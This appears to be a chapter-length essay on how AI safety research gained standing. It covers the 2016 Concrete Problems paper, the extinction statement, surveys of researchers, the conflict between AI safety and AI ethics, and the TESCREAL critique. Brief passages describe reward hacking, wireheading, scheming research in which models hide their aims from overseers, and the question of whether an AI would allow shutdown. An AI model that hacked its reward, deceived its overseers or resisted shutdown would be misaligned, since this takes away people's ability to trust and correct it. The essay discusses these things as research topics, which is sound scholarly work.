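In June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave the most direct answer to the complaint that there was nothing to work on. It proposed five problems that its authors considered ready for experiments and illustrated each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. Three of the six authors worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, and the others were at OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley.

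| Problem | What can go wrong | The cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding negative side effects | The objective covers the task and ignores everything else | Knocks over a vase because that way it cleans faster |
| Avoiding reward hacking | The system finds a cheap way to score well that defeats the purpose | Switches off its vision so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Checking the system's behaviour properly is too expensive to do often | Has to tell lost phones from sweet wrappers without asking everyone in the office |
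| Safe exploration | The system tries something harmful while learning | Puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Robustness to distributional shift | The system meets conditions unlike those it trained in | Uses office methods on a factory floor |

The problem of side effects shows how this kind of research works. A designer can penalise a robot for breaking a vase, but the room contains too many other things to list. The designer might instead penalise any change to the room, using a penalty that grows with the distance *d*(*s<sub>i</sub>*, *s<sub>0</sub>*) between its present state, *s<sub>i</sub>*, and its starting state, *s<sub>0</sub>*. But a robot with this penalty would also try to stop everybody else from changing anything.

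A more refined version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. This ignores changes that would have happened anyway, but "doing nothing" is hard to define. A robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box, for example, can cause harm. The result also depends on how the designer describes the room, since a spinning fan can count as constant change or as no change.

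Amodei and colleagues also considered penalising the robot's influence instead of its effects, using a measure called empowerment, which is roughly how much information the robot's choice of actions could carry about what happens next. But a button that cuts power to a million homes counts for only one bit, because the robot can only press it or not. If somebody in the room is writing down everything the robot does, the measure reaches its maximum, although the robot may be affecting almost nothing. A robot penalised for empowerment might even smash the vase now to remove the option of smashing it later.

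None of these proposals solves the problem, but a graduate student could program each one into a simulated room and see how it fails, which was not true of the proposals in *Superintelligence*.

In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), Amodei and colleagues defined their subject as accidents, meaning "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design", and noted that public discussions often call the effort to reduce this risk "AI safety". They wrote that public debate had dwelt on extreme scenarios, such as superintelligent agents with the wrong objectives. They thought "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios", which could lead to imprecise speculation. They listed FHI and MIRI under "Futurist Community" and described MIRI's work as more philosophical than their own "empirical study of practical safety problems".

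This is boundary work, and it described the paper's method accurately. But the people, money and ideas behind "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" were less separate. Paul Christiano, a co-author, had spent a week in 2012 working on a mathematical problem at MIRI's office, and a Future of Life Institute grant helped pay for his work on the paper. The acknowledgements thank Toby Ord, Nick Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky, all prominent effective altruists. MIRI had already studied "wireheading", in which a system seizes control of its own reward signal, and the paper's problem of reward hacking generalises it. Christiano and his co-authors disclosed all of this. They also did not deny the larger danger, since they expected the problems they described to matter more as AI became more capable.

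The list was still in use in 2024, when *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* introduced AI safety with the same robot example. The paper also notes that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues defined the subject more broadly in 2022, to include the monitoring of AI systems and their effects on the wider systems around them.

### A sentence for mainstream researchers to sign

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety dropped the cautious vocabulary and published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed.

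The centre explained that many people found it difficult to voice such concerns, and that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared them. The names therefore mattered more than the sentence they signed, because a researcher who had kept quiet for fear of looking foolish could now point to Hinton. The sentence gave no probability, mechanism or policy, so people who disagreed about all three could easily sign it.

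LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and had signed the 2015 letter, did not sign this one. Ng responded that AI would be part of the solution to dangers such as pandemics and climate change, and that its development should speed up.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the "hundreds of luminaries" who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk as evidence of a "broad consensus in the field" that misaligned AI is a serious threat. A list of signatures cannot establish a consensus, because it leaves out the people who declined to sign. It does show that by 2023 distinguished researchers could talk about extinction without losing their standing.

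The statements Amodei signed show how far the acceptable language had moved. He signed the 2023 statement as head of Anthropic and, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), also signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The latter warns that AI progress might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", which is close to the scenario he and his co-authors had set aside ten years earlier.

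### What surveys of AI researchers found

Surveys can estimate how many researchers are worried, but the estimates vary widely with the question. The best-known figures come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which 2,778 researchers answered. One version of a question asked for the probability that future AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who received this version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

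*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of researchers who had recently published AI papers. The survey received 4,260 usable responses to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. More chose malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or the effect on jobs (7%). The team, who study science and technology at University College London, present the 3% as a corrective to AI safety's focus on "long-term, speculative risks".

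These results are compatible. Somebody can think there is a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction and still worry most about fraud or propaganda, which are already here. The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. They had separate categories for alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified fears about safety, and people losing their agency. Adding all of these to existential risk gives a total of 12%, which is an upper limit because one answer could fall into several categories. Even at 12%, these concerns together would be a minority concern, level with malicious use.

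Each camp also doubts the other's method. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk and treats researchers as if they could forecast the future. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the AI Impacts survey. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that the survey encouraged "baseless speculation" without specifying how extinction would happen. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that there should be at least one survey of whether most researchers think existential risk is a concern. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she blames misunderstandings for the survey's poor reputation among some people.

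Van Erven has a point about vagueness, but a question that never mentions extinction is biased too, because it measures what comes to mind first. Self-selection is a more serious problem. Only about 5% of the people whom O'Donovan and colleagues invited completed their survey, and people with strong views may be more likely to reply. Self-selection can have a large effect. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience gave a mean probability of 50.5% on a similar question, about three times the researchers' figure.

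Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people to find out whether experts know the ideas they accept or reject. Most were academics, with some engineers and about 9% safety researchers. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or had heard only the name. The share was 63% for instrumental convergence and 58% for scalable oversight, although scalable oversight was one of the five problems in the 2016 paper that Amodei and colleagues had written for this audience.

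The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such terms. Field concludes that AI safety researchers should start by explaining their concepts better. That may help, but the correlation may also arise because people who are already worried read more about the subject. Many of the same experts were also unfamiliar with specialist terms outside AI safety. For example, 41% didn't know Markov random fields, a standard tool in machine learning, or knew only the name. The safety researchers were less familiar with such machine learning concepts than their colleagues were.

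Even so, 77% of Field's respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Ng's view still had support, with 42% agreeing that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists, is too far away to be worth worrying about, so some respondents must have agreed with both statements. According to a summary by O'Donovan and colleagues, Bao and colleagues found similar ambivalence in a 2025 study of 2,352 AI scientists, in which the largest group, about 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits.

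Most of these answers are old by the standards of the field, and opinion may have shifted since. O'Donovan and colleagues published in March 2026, but their respondents had answered in June and July 2024. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. This result cannot be compared with the 5% to measure a trend, because researchers can favour slowing development without expecting extinction.

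### What the recasting left out

Some people in AI safety think the field gained respectability by giving up its hardest questions. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) provides some support for this. It focuses on problems that were ready for experiments, which ruled out anything that only a much more capable system would do. Whether an AI would let people switch it off is central to the older literature, but the paper's discussion of side effects mentions it in a parenthesis, as "an interesting problem in its own right". Bostrom's scenario of a system that behaves well until it is strong is not among the paper's five problems.

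Many safety researchers would reply that the older literature needed the discipline. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 of them in 2023 and early 2024, and nine complained that the field had relied too much on abstract arguments, including those in *Superintelligence*. One of the nine, Alex Turner, cited Bostrom's warning against training an advanced AI by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Bostrom argued that the AI would come to pursue the reward itself. Turner considers it "entirely mistaken" to treat this as an inherent property of the method. Some systems may come to pursue reward, but researchers have to find out which ones do.

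McLean's sample is small, and nobody from MIRI took part, although several people criticised MIRI's work. Evan Hubinger defended it, saying that when MIRI did its most theoretical research, there were no capable general-purpose models to experiment on, so theory was the best anyone could do. By the time of the interview, he thought the best work was all empirical.

His argument also helps defend the 2016 paper, because it implies that what the paper left out was only temporarily untestable. Researchers now run experiments on "scheming", in which an AI system hides its aims from the people overseeing it, which is close to what Bostrom had described. So the recasting narrowed the research at first, and better models later allowed researchers to widen it again.

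That has not ended the complaints about narrowness, but they are now more often about funders and employers. Transformer reports that Hendrycks called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations a neural network performs, "misguided". He attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who read papers before publication, mostly for how they would look. Researchers may never start a project if they expect it to get stuck in that review. A company's veto probably narrows research more than academic taste does, because authors can still post a paper online after a peer reviewer rejects it.

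### Forums outside the universities

Critics also make nearly the opposite charge, that safety researchers are insular and never properly joined the academic world. Many publish first, or only, on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. According to Transformer, even people who work on alignment professionally must earn "significant trust" from existing members to join the Forum, for example by posting a lot of good work on LessWrong. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that people outside academia gave him for avoiding the usual machine learning venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write papers for those venues, and they were too busy.

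Eight of the 17 people McLean interviewed thought the field was too insular. Two of them wanted more contact with academia, and two others were thinking of the field's poor relations with AI ethics. Holly Elmore suspected that the isolation was deliberate because the rationalists wanted to work only with people who saw things as they did.

Safety researchers also have practical reasons to skip peer review. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier "is like three years in the rest of the world". Peer review in computer science is also in poor shape. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and so many now hand the job to ChatGPT that ICML, a leading machine learning conference, has publicly condemned the practice. Other machine learning researchers also post papers before review. The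 criticism of safety researchers for skipping review would be stronger if the process worked well.

But speed doesn't remove the need for independent checking, as the research on scheming shows. In 2025 a group of researchers compared this work with experiments fifty years earlier, in which scientists trying to teach apes language read too much into their results. They pointed out that most papers on scheming come from a small, close-knit set of authors who already expect dangerous AI and may overinterpret ambiguous behaviour. They took the risk seriously and wanted better evidence for it. Reviewers from outside that circle are well placed to ask whether a model was scheming or just following a badly worded prompt. Forum commenters can ask this too, but only if there are sceptics among them.

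Several readers who replied to the article on Transformer praised it, but one thought most of the critique was a few years out of date and doubted that a fair comparison would show academia to be less insular. Another wrote that most scholars in MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, publish at a main conference, and that Britain's AI Security Institute had offered £15 million in grants to attract traditional academics. These are claims in a comment thread, but they fit the count in *Whose Safety?*, which found that AI safety's share of accepted papers rose more than tenfold over six years. The field is no longer cut off from conferences, though some of its most influential arguments may still appear elsewhere.

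### Where safety researchers work now

AI companies and non-profits now do an increasing share of safety research, and probably most of the work on the strongest models. The publication Transformer, whose main funder also pays for much of the non-profit work, reports this shift but doesn't count researchers or papers. It attributes the shift mostly to resources. In 2025 training a frontier model took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, and a doctoral student's average stipend was about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. Many researchers also believe they need a job in industry to study the best models, although some company employees say they have little more access than academics.

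Each kind of employer has a drawback for safety researchers. Companies have the models, but from about 2022 they became stricter about what their staff could publish. Non-profits such as Apollo Research and Redwood Research have more freedom, but depend on a small group of donors, many with ties to effective altruism. Universities offer independence but can't afford the computing power.

In universities, AI safety has gained more in standing than in its share of research. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that academics used to be as suspicious of the alignment community as they would be of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". She now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" and says that academia has no shortage of students for it. Their teachers are less convinced; the academics in Field's survey leaned slightly towards agreeing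 that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated.

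## AI safety and AI ethics as rival research communities

*Whose Safety?* counts 318 papers on AI ethics and 34 on AI safety accepted by eight leading AI conferences in 2020. Ethics researchers were therefore well established at these conferences when safety researchers arrived, who also said they wanted to prevent harm from AI but mostly focused on different harms. The two groups had disagreed for years before an open letter in March 2023 turned their disagreement into a public quarrel.

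### The pause letter and the reply

The Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The paper argued that large language models string together likely words without understanding them and absorb prejudices from their training text. Gebru and Mitchell had led Google's ethical AI team, and both left the company during the dispute over the paper.

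All four rejected the letter within days. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with several of its recommendations, such as watermarks to distinguish synthetic from real media, which they had proposed in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals and directed attention to imaginary "powerful digital minds". *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, attributes present harms to "the acts of people and corporations". On this view, a warning about what AI might do excuses the companies that deploy it. The four wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

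They also called the Future of Life Institute a longtermist organisation and said its letter did not surprise them, but that they were dismayed so many computing professionals had signed it. This is boundary work of the kind Gieryn found in Edinburgh, since they were separating a movement from a profession and telling the professionals who had signed that they were on the wrong side.

Other objections concerned the letter itself. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said it was unclear what "more powerful than GPT4" meant, and that the letter's priorities benefited supporters of the Future of Life Institute, to which, Reuters noted, Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor. Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little* reported that Bender called the letter a "hot mess" and argued that such warnings help AI companies by making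 them seem more powerful than they are. Some early signatures were also fake. In *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023), the institute said that people had added them maliciously before it was ready to publish, and that signatories did not have to agree with the institute about everything.

Bender's point about publicity applies better to vague warnings than to this letter, which asked for a halt to the companies' most valuable work. Mitchell's point about the missing definition is stronger, because nobody can verify a pause without knowing which systems it covers.

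### Complaints in both directions

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) collects what the AI safety and AI ethics communities say about each other. It capitalizes "Ethics" and "Alignment" to mark them as stereotypes that many researchers do not fit.

Ethics researchers complain that alignment researchers, who are largely highly educated white men from affluent, secular backgrounds, present their own priorities as those of humanity. They also say that alignment attracts money, students and government posts that could have supported work on existing harms. Some ethics researchers lost their jobs for raising such harms, then watched the companies involved embrace alignment. Alignment researchers complain that their critics dismiss the danger with words such as "fetish" and "pseudo-religious" instead of arguments. If AI is going to escape human control, they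 say, working only on algorithmic bias is like rearranging the deckchairs on the *Titanic*.

Prominent people on the safety side have publicly ranked future threats from AI above present harms. When an interviewer asked Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he answered that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter" (quoted in *Whose Safety?*). Geoffrey Hinton told Rolling Stone that AI replacing humans as "the apex intelligence" was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Both statements follow if extinction is likely enough, but someone who has spent a career documenting wrongful arrests will probably take them to mean that their work doesn't matter.

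Bristow and colleagues trace much of the quarrel to a factual disagreement. Alignment researchers generally expect that people will eventually be able to build autonomous systems they cannot control, while ethics researchers consider this very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Anyone who thinks the risk is close to zero will consider money spent on it wasted, and may suspect the motives of those who spend it.

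Even if the two groups agreed about the probability, they could still divide a budget differently, because they also tend to have different values. Alignment research mostly reflects a utilitarian concern for the greatest number of people, including future generations. Ethics researchers give priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens.

Despite the rivalry between AI safety and AI ethics, Bristow and colleagues find that both communities distrust companies' commitment to responsible AI, blame competitive pressure for many harms, and support many of the same policies.

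### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms soon spread beyond AI ethics. *Big bang, low bar* responds to a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a committee of Britain's House of Lords, while not ruling out a catastrophe, called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyber attacks and disinformation.

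The complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is right only if such talk causes something that takes effort away from those harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates these two steps and finds both doubtful. One version of the complaint holds that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, but the success of ChatGPT could have caused the investment, which then led more people to worry about extinction. The paper concedes more to another version, which blames technology executives, because executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could well be a distraction. Still, their companies also talk a great deal about immediate harms that can damage their brands.

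Defenders of safety research add that concern about one danger from AI need not reduce concern about others. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that someone alarmed by one danger is more likely to take the others seriously.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about existential risk from AI draws people's attention away from its immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, run from February to June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about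 benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

The existential headlines worked as intended. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen:

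| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first study) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second study) | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second study) | +0.11 |

Only the drop in perceived impact supports the distraction claim. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests some effects will appear by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop had a p-value of 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and it did not recur in the larger third study. The only change in the table that remained significant after correction was the rise in perceived capability in the first study, which is the opposite of distraction. In every group of the third study, participants also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

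These results are strong evidence against the idea that frightening headlines use up people's concern, but much weaker evidence about institutions. Participants rated each harm separately, so they could raise one rating without lowering another, whereas a minister with time for one bill has to choose. In the first two studies, Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to rank outcomes, which is closer to such a choice, but their published test of the distraction claim uses the ratings. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes made a more cautious claim than the article's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

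*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reaches the same judgement but leaves open whether distraction affects political agendas, funding and regulators' attention, which are ethics researchers' main concerns. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), Lazar and Nelson pointed out that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from current systems. The timing is suspicious, but companies sometimes cut staff for other reasons.

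Safety research grew at the conferences without shrinking ethics research. *Whose Safety?* found that the number of ethics papers almost quadrupled, and that their share of accepted papers stayed between 5% and 7% throughout. A count of papers cannot rule out that ethics research would have grown even faster without a rival.

### Who works with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller measured the split through co-authorship. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, kept those containing at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, and used a language model to discard irrelevant ones. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

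Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing the number of safety keywords it matched by its total number of matches. The 2,874 papers that scored 1 were "pure" safety, the 2,959 that scored 0 were pure ethics, and the other 609 were mixed. They combined each author's papers to score authors in the same way, then studied the 4,564 people who had written at least two.

They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between members of the same group. The two groups were similar in size, so random pairing would have put only about half of collaborations within a group. Of the collaborations that included a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher. Of those that included an ethics researcher, 68.2% were with another ethics researcher.

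The overall figure is higher than both of the others because a collaboration between the two groups lowers each group's share but counts only once in the total. Let *a* be the number of collaborations between two safety researchers, *b* the number between two ethics researchers, and *c* the number between a researcher from each group. The safety share is *a*/(*a* + *c*), the ethics share is *b*/(*b* + *c*), and the overall share is (*a* + *b*)/(*a* + *b* + *c*). If the two groups' shares are 73.5% and 68.2%, the overall share is 83.1%, as reported.

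This doesn't account for collaborations with anyone outside the two groups, yet 51% of the repeat authors were mixed. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem to have either left the mixed authors out of the calculation or assigned each of them to a side. Leaving them out would remove the researchers most likely to work with both groups. If they were assigned to sides, many of the "safety" and "ethics" researchers in the result would have published on both subjects. The method also creates some of the similarity it measures, because writing a safety paper together makes both researchers count as more "safety".

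Roytburg and Miller also conclude that a few people connect the two fields. In their data, 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher ran through the best-connected 5% of authors. (Their abstract attributes more than 85% of the bridging connections to 5% of papers, but the detailed results are for authors.) When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random among the same people, the figure was still 86.4%. A few prolific people connect nearly everybody in most academic networks, so the concentration is weak evidence of anything particular to safety and ethics.

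The share of researcher pairs who can reach each other at all is a better sign of separation. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random. The gap is real but modest, and it may be wider outside the conferences, since Roytburg and Miller did not include preprints and much safety writing appears only on forums.

They recommend joint conference tracks with mixed review panels, and tests that require a model to resist misuse and treat groups fairly at the same time. Both proposals seem sensible even if the 83.1% figure overstates the split.

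### How a definition draws the line

In November 2026 Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro published *Whose Safety?*, which examines what the two fields study instead of who works with whom. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers by title and abstract, and 2,182 were labeled as safety and 4,226 as ethics. Only eight of the safety papers mentioned race, six of them just as a dataset attribute, and none named Black communities. About 11% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

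Silva and Oduro warn that one result is "partly true by construction". Their instructions for classifying papers placed research on social bias in language models under ethics, unless a paper treated it mainly as a safety problem of the most advanced models. A finding that research on race belongs to ethics would therefore largely repeat the instructions. They say they avoid this problem with three measures that do not depend on the classification, including how often safety papers mention race. But that measure does depend on it, because the instructions had already excluded most papers about racial bias from the safety group.

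Their two other measures are more reliable. Of the 254 papers in either field that focused on race, only three described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. 55% of the 254 appeared at three ethics conferences that published 2.5% of all the papers. These results show a division in how researchers write and where they publish, however the papers are classified.

Silva and Oduro checked their classification against the one in *Mind the Gap*, and the two studies turn out to disagree about what safety research is:

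| | Roytburg and Miller | *Whose Safety?* |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as safety | A broad agenda that includes robustness, verification and explainability | Work on highly capable systems: alignment, interpretability, misuse and catastrophic risk |
| Papers on both subjects | 609 "mixed" papers | No such class; each paper gets one label |
| Safety papers | 2,874 | 2,182 |
| Ethics papers | 2,959 | 4,226 |

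The new study matched 4,317 papers with ones Roytburg and Miller had classified. Of the papers they had called ethics, 81% were also classified as ethics in the new study. Only 27% of the papers they had called safety were still classified as safety, and most of the others became "reliability" or general machine learning. The boundary of ethics is fairly stable between the studies, but the boundary of safety depends heavily on who draws it, and so does the claim that safety overtook ethics in 2025.

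Classifying papers as safety or ethics can therefore create the division it seems to measure. If each paper gets only one label, none can count as both, even those written with both fields in mind. Researchers who read that safety research ignores race may then submit their own work on race elsewhere, which would make the next count more lopsided.

Silva and Oduro chose a narrow definition because it matches the safety frameworks in which AI companies set out which dangers would make them add safeguards or stop. These frameworks mostly cover weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and loss of control, and few include a threshold for discrimination. Companies build tests for the dangers in their frameworks, and Silva and Oduro argue that these tests influence which research gets funded and published.

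They explain the absence of race from safety research partly by tracing AI safety to eugenics, following the TESCREAL argument. Counts of abstracts cannot establish a motive, and one of their findings fits this explanation badly. If safety researchers ignored race because they cared only about catastrophe, their papers should be about catastrophe. But control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk account for only 28 of the 2,182 papers. Most of the others concern interpretability, attacks on models and alignment training, and 94% rely on automated metrics. A simpler explanation is that these conferences reward research that measures models and doesn't require talking to people.

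The division still makes some findings less likely to reach the engineers who need them. Several papers in the study found that filters for toxic language, and even alignment training, harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. These harms are side effects of safety techniques, but the papers were framed and published as ethics, where the engineers who build those techniques are less likely to look.

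### Should one field cover every harm?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini want to remove the boundary between AI safety and AI ethics by counting all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI as AI safety. They judge this definition by whether it explains what existing safety research has in common and whether it helps to reduce harm.

A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both. Researchers can use the same methods to filter that text or inspect the model's internal workings, whichever harm they have in mind. If AI safety covers only future catastrophes, two teams could run the same experiment on a current model, and only the team that added a paragraph about future systems would be doing safety research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this gatekeeping, and it rewards people who already hold the favored beliefs.

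For the second standard, they compare three imaginary research communities. One ranks projects only by how much harm they are expected to prevent, another considers only catastrophic harm from future systems, and the third accepts only engineering methods. They conclude that the first community would prevent the most harm. They answer the objection that work on catastrophes would then lose out by saying that it would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it prevents more harm than other work.

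This comparison is too easy because its assumptions guarantee that the unrestricted community wins. No real funder knows how much harm a project will prevent. A committee choosing between an audit of hiring software and research on deceptive AI would probably favour whichever result it could check sooner, which would often be the audit. Research on rare disasters may need protection from this competition, just as a hospital keeps an intensive care unit even when most patients need something else. Harding and Kirk-Giannini are more convincing when they recommend that the two groups publish in the same places, that companies not keep separate ethics and safety teams, and that funders not require applicants to mention catastrophe.

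Even Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition of AI safety would leave out part of AI ethics. They accept that questions about legitimate power, or about justice for people whom AI has already harmed, are not mainly about preventing harm. An ethics researcher might reasonably worry that merging the two fields under this definition would turn every political question into a question of risk.

### Two meanings of "safe"

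Lazar and Nelson ask whose terms should define safety. In 2023 they argued that the field's technical agenda was inadequate, and that "only a sociotechnical approach", which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it, could limit the dangers of advanced AI. "Only" is too strong if it suggests that institutions can replace technical work, since a regulator needs technical tools to detect a model that hides its aims. But technical work can't establish which harms are acceptable or who should bear them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition doesn't either, because researchers who set out to reduce harm have already assumed what counts as harm.

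Wang compares two American documents, the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and California's vetoed bill SB 1047, whose definitions of safety can lead to opposite judgments of the same system. Suppose a company uses a large general-purpose model to screen job applicants, and the model rejects Black applicants more often than equally qualified white ones. Under the Blueprint, which Wang links to conventional safety science, the system is unsafe because it does harm in ordinary use, and the remedies include limits on the data it uses and audits by independent institutions. The same model could count as safe under SB 1047 because it has caused no deaths or infrastructure failures.

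Now suppose the company corrects the bias, but the model will still give a determined attacker effective help with shutting down a power grid. An audit of its hiring decisions would not detect this danger, which the Californian bill was written to address. Dealing with the hiring bias requires statisticians, employment lawyers and records of real applicants, while dealing with the risk to the grid requires security specialists who try to elicit harmful output from the model before an attacker does. A government that adopts only one of the definitions will consult one set of experts and have little reason to fund the other.

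Vice President Kamala Harris challenged this choice at the British government's AI safety summit in November 2023. Wang quotes her asking whether an abusive partner's explicit deepfakes are not "existential" for the woman he threatens with them. Harris was stretching the word, which normally refers to the fate of humanity. She applied the pause letter's vocabulary, which the "Stochastic Parrots" authors had rejected, to the harms they cared about.

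Some companies have used both meanings of safety in one document. According to *Whose Safety?*, Cohere's safety framework covers discriminatory results from ordinary use, and NVIDIA's lists "unlawful discrimination at scale" as a risk that an independent ethics committee must review.

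## The TESCREAL argument and the replies to it

Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots", and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, have also made a broader case against AI safety. They argue that seven related ideologies with roots in eugenics lie behind the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In their view, people who warn that AGI could kill everyone belong to the same movement as the people building it.

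Gebru and Torres published *The TESCREAL Bundle* in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024, but they had been using the acronym in public since the year before. They coined it to save space. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a 2023 discussion, Torres gives Nick Bostrom as an example. In the draft, they had to explain that he was a transhumanist, had taken part in the Extropian movement, expected the Singularity, was a close colleague of the cosmist Ben Goertzel, had ties to the rationalists and effective altruists, and had helped to found longtermism. Explaining this much about everyone else made the paper unmanageable, so they reduced the list to its initials.

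### The argument in five premises

Their argument has five premises:

1. Seven ideologies provide much of the motive for building AGI: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.
2. These ideologies form a single bundle, because they share members, ideas and origins.
3. The bundle grew out of the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century, and attitudes such as racism and ableism remain widespread in the movement to build AGI.
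4. The resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while the people responsible use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability.
5. Engineers can develop safety protocols for a system with a defined task, but not for one that is supposed to do everything.

Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should work on systems with defined tasks instead of trying to build AGI.

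That recommendation depends mostly on the point about safety protocols. The history of the ideologies is meant to explain why people want AGI, and its accuracy doesn't depend on whether AGI is safe to build.

### One bundle or seven ideologies

Torres calls transhumanism the "backbone" of the bundle. Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement, and singularitarianism is a version centred on the Singularity. Cosmism adds the colonisation of space and "space-time engineering", which means reshaping the universe at its most fundamental level. Russian thinkers developed an early form in the nineteenth century, but Gebru and Torres mean the modern form that Goertzel set out. By these definitions, the first four letters of the acronym all stand for kinds of transhumanism, so some overlap is to be expected. It is harder to say whether rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism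 belong with them.

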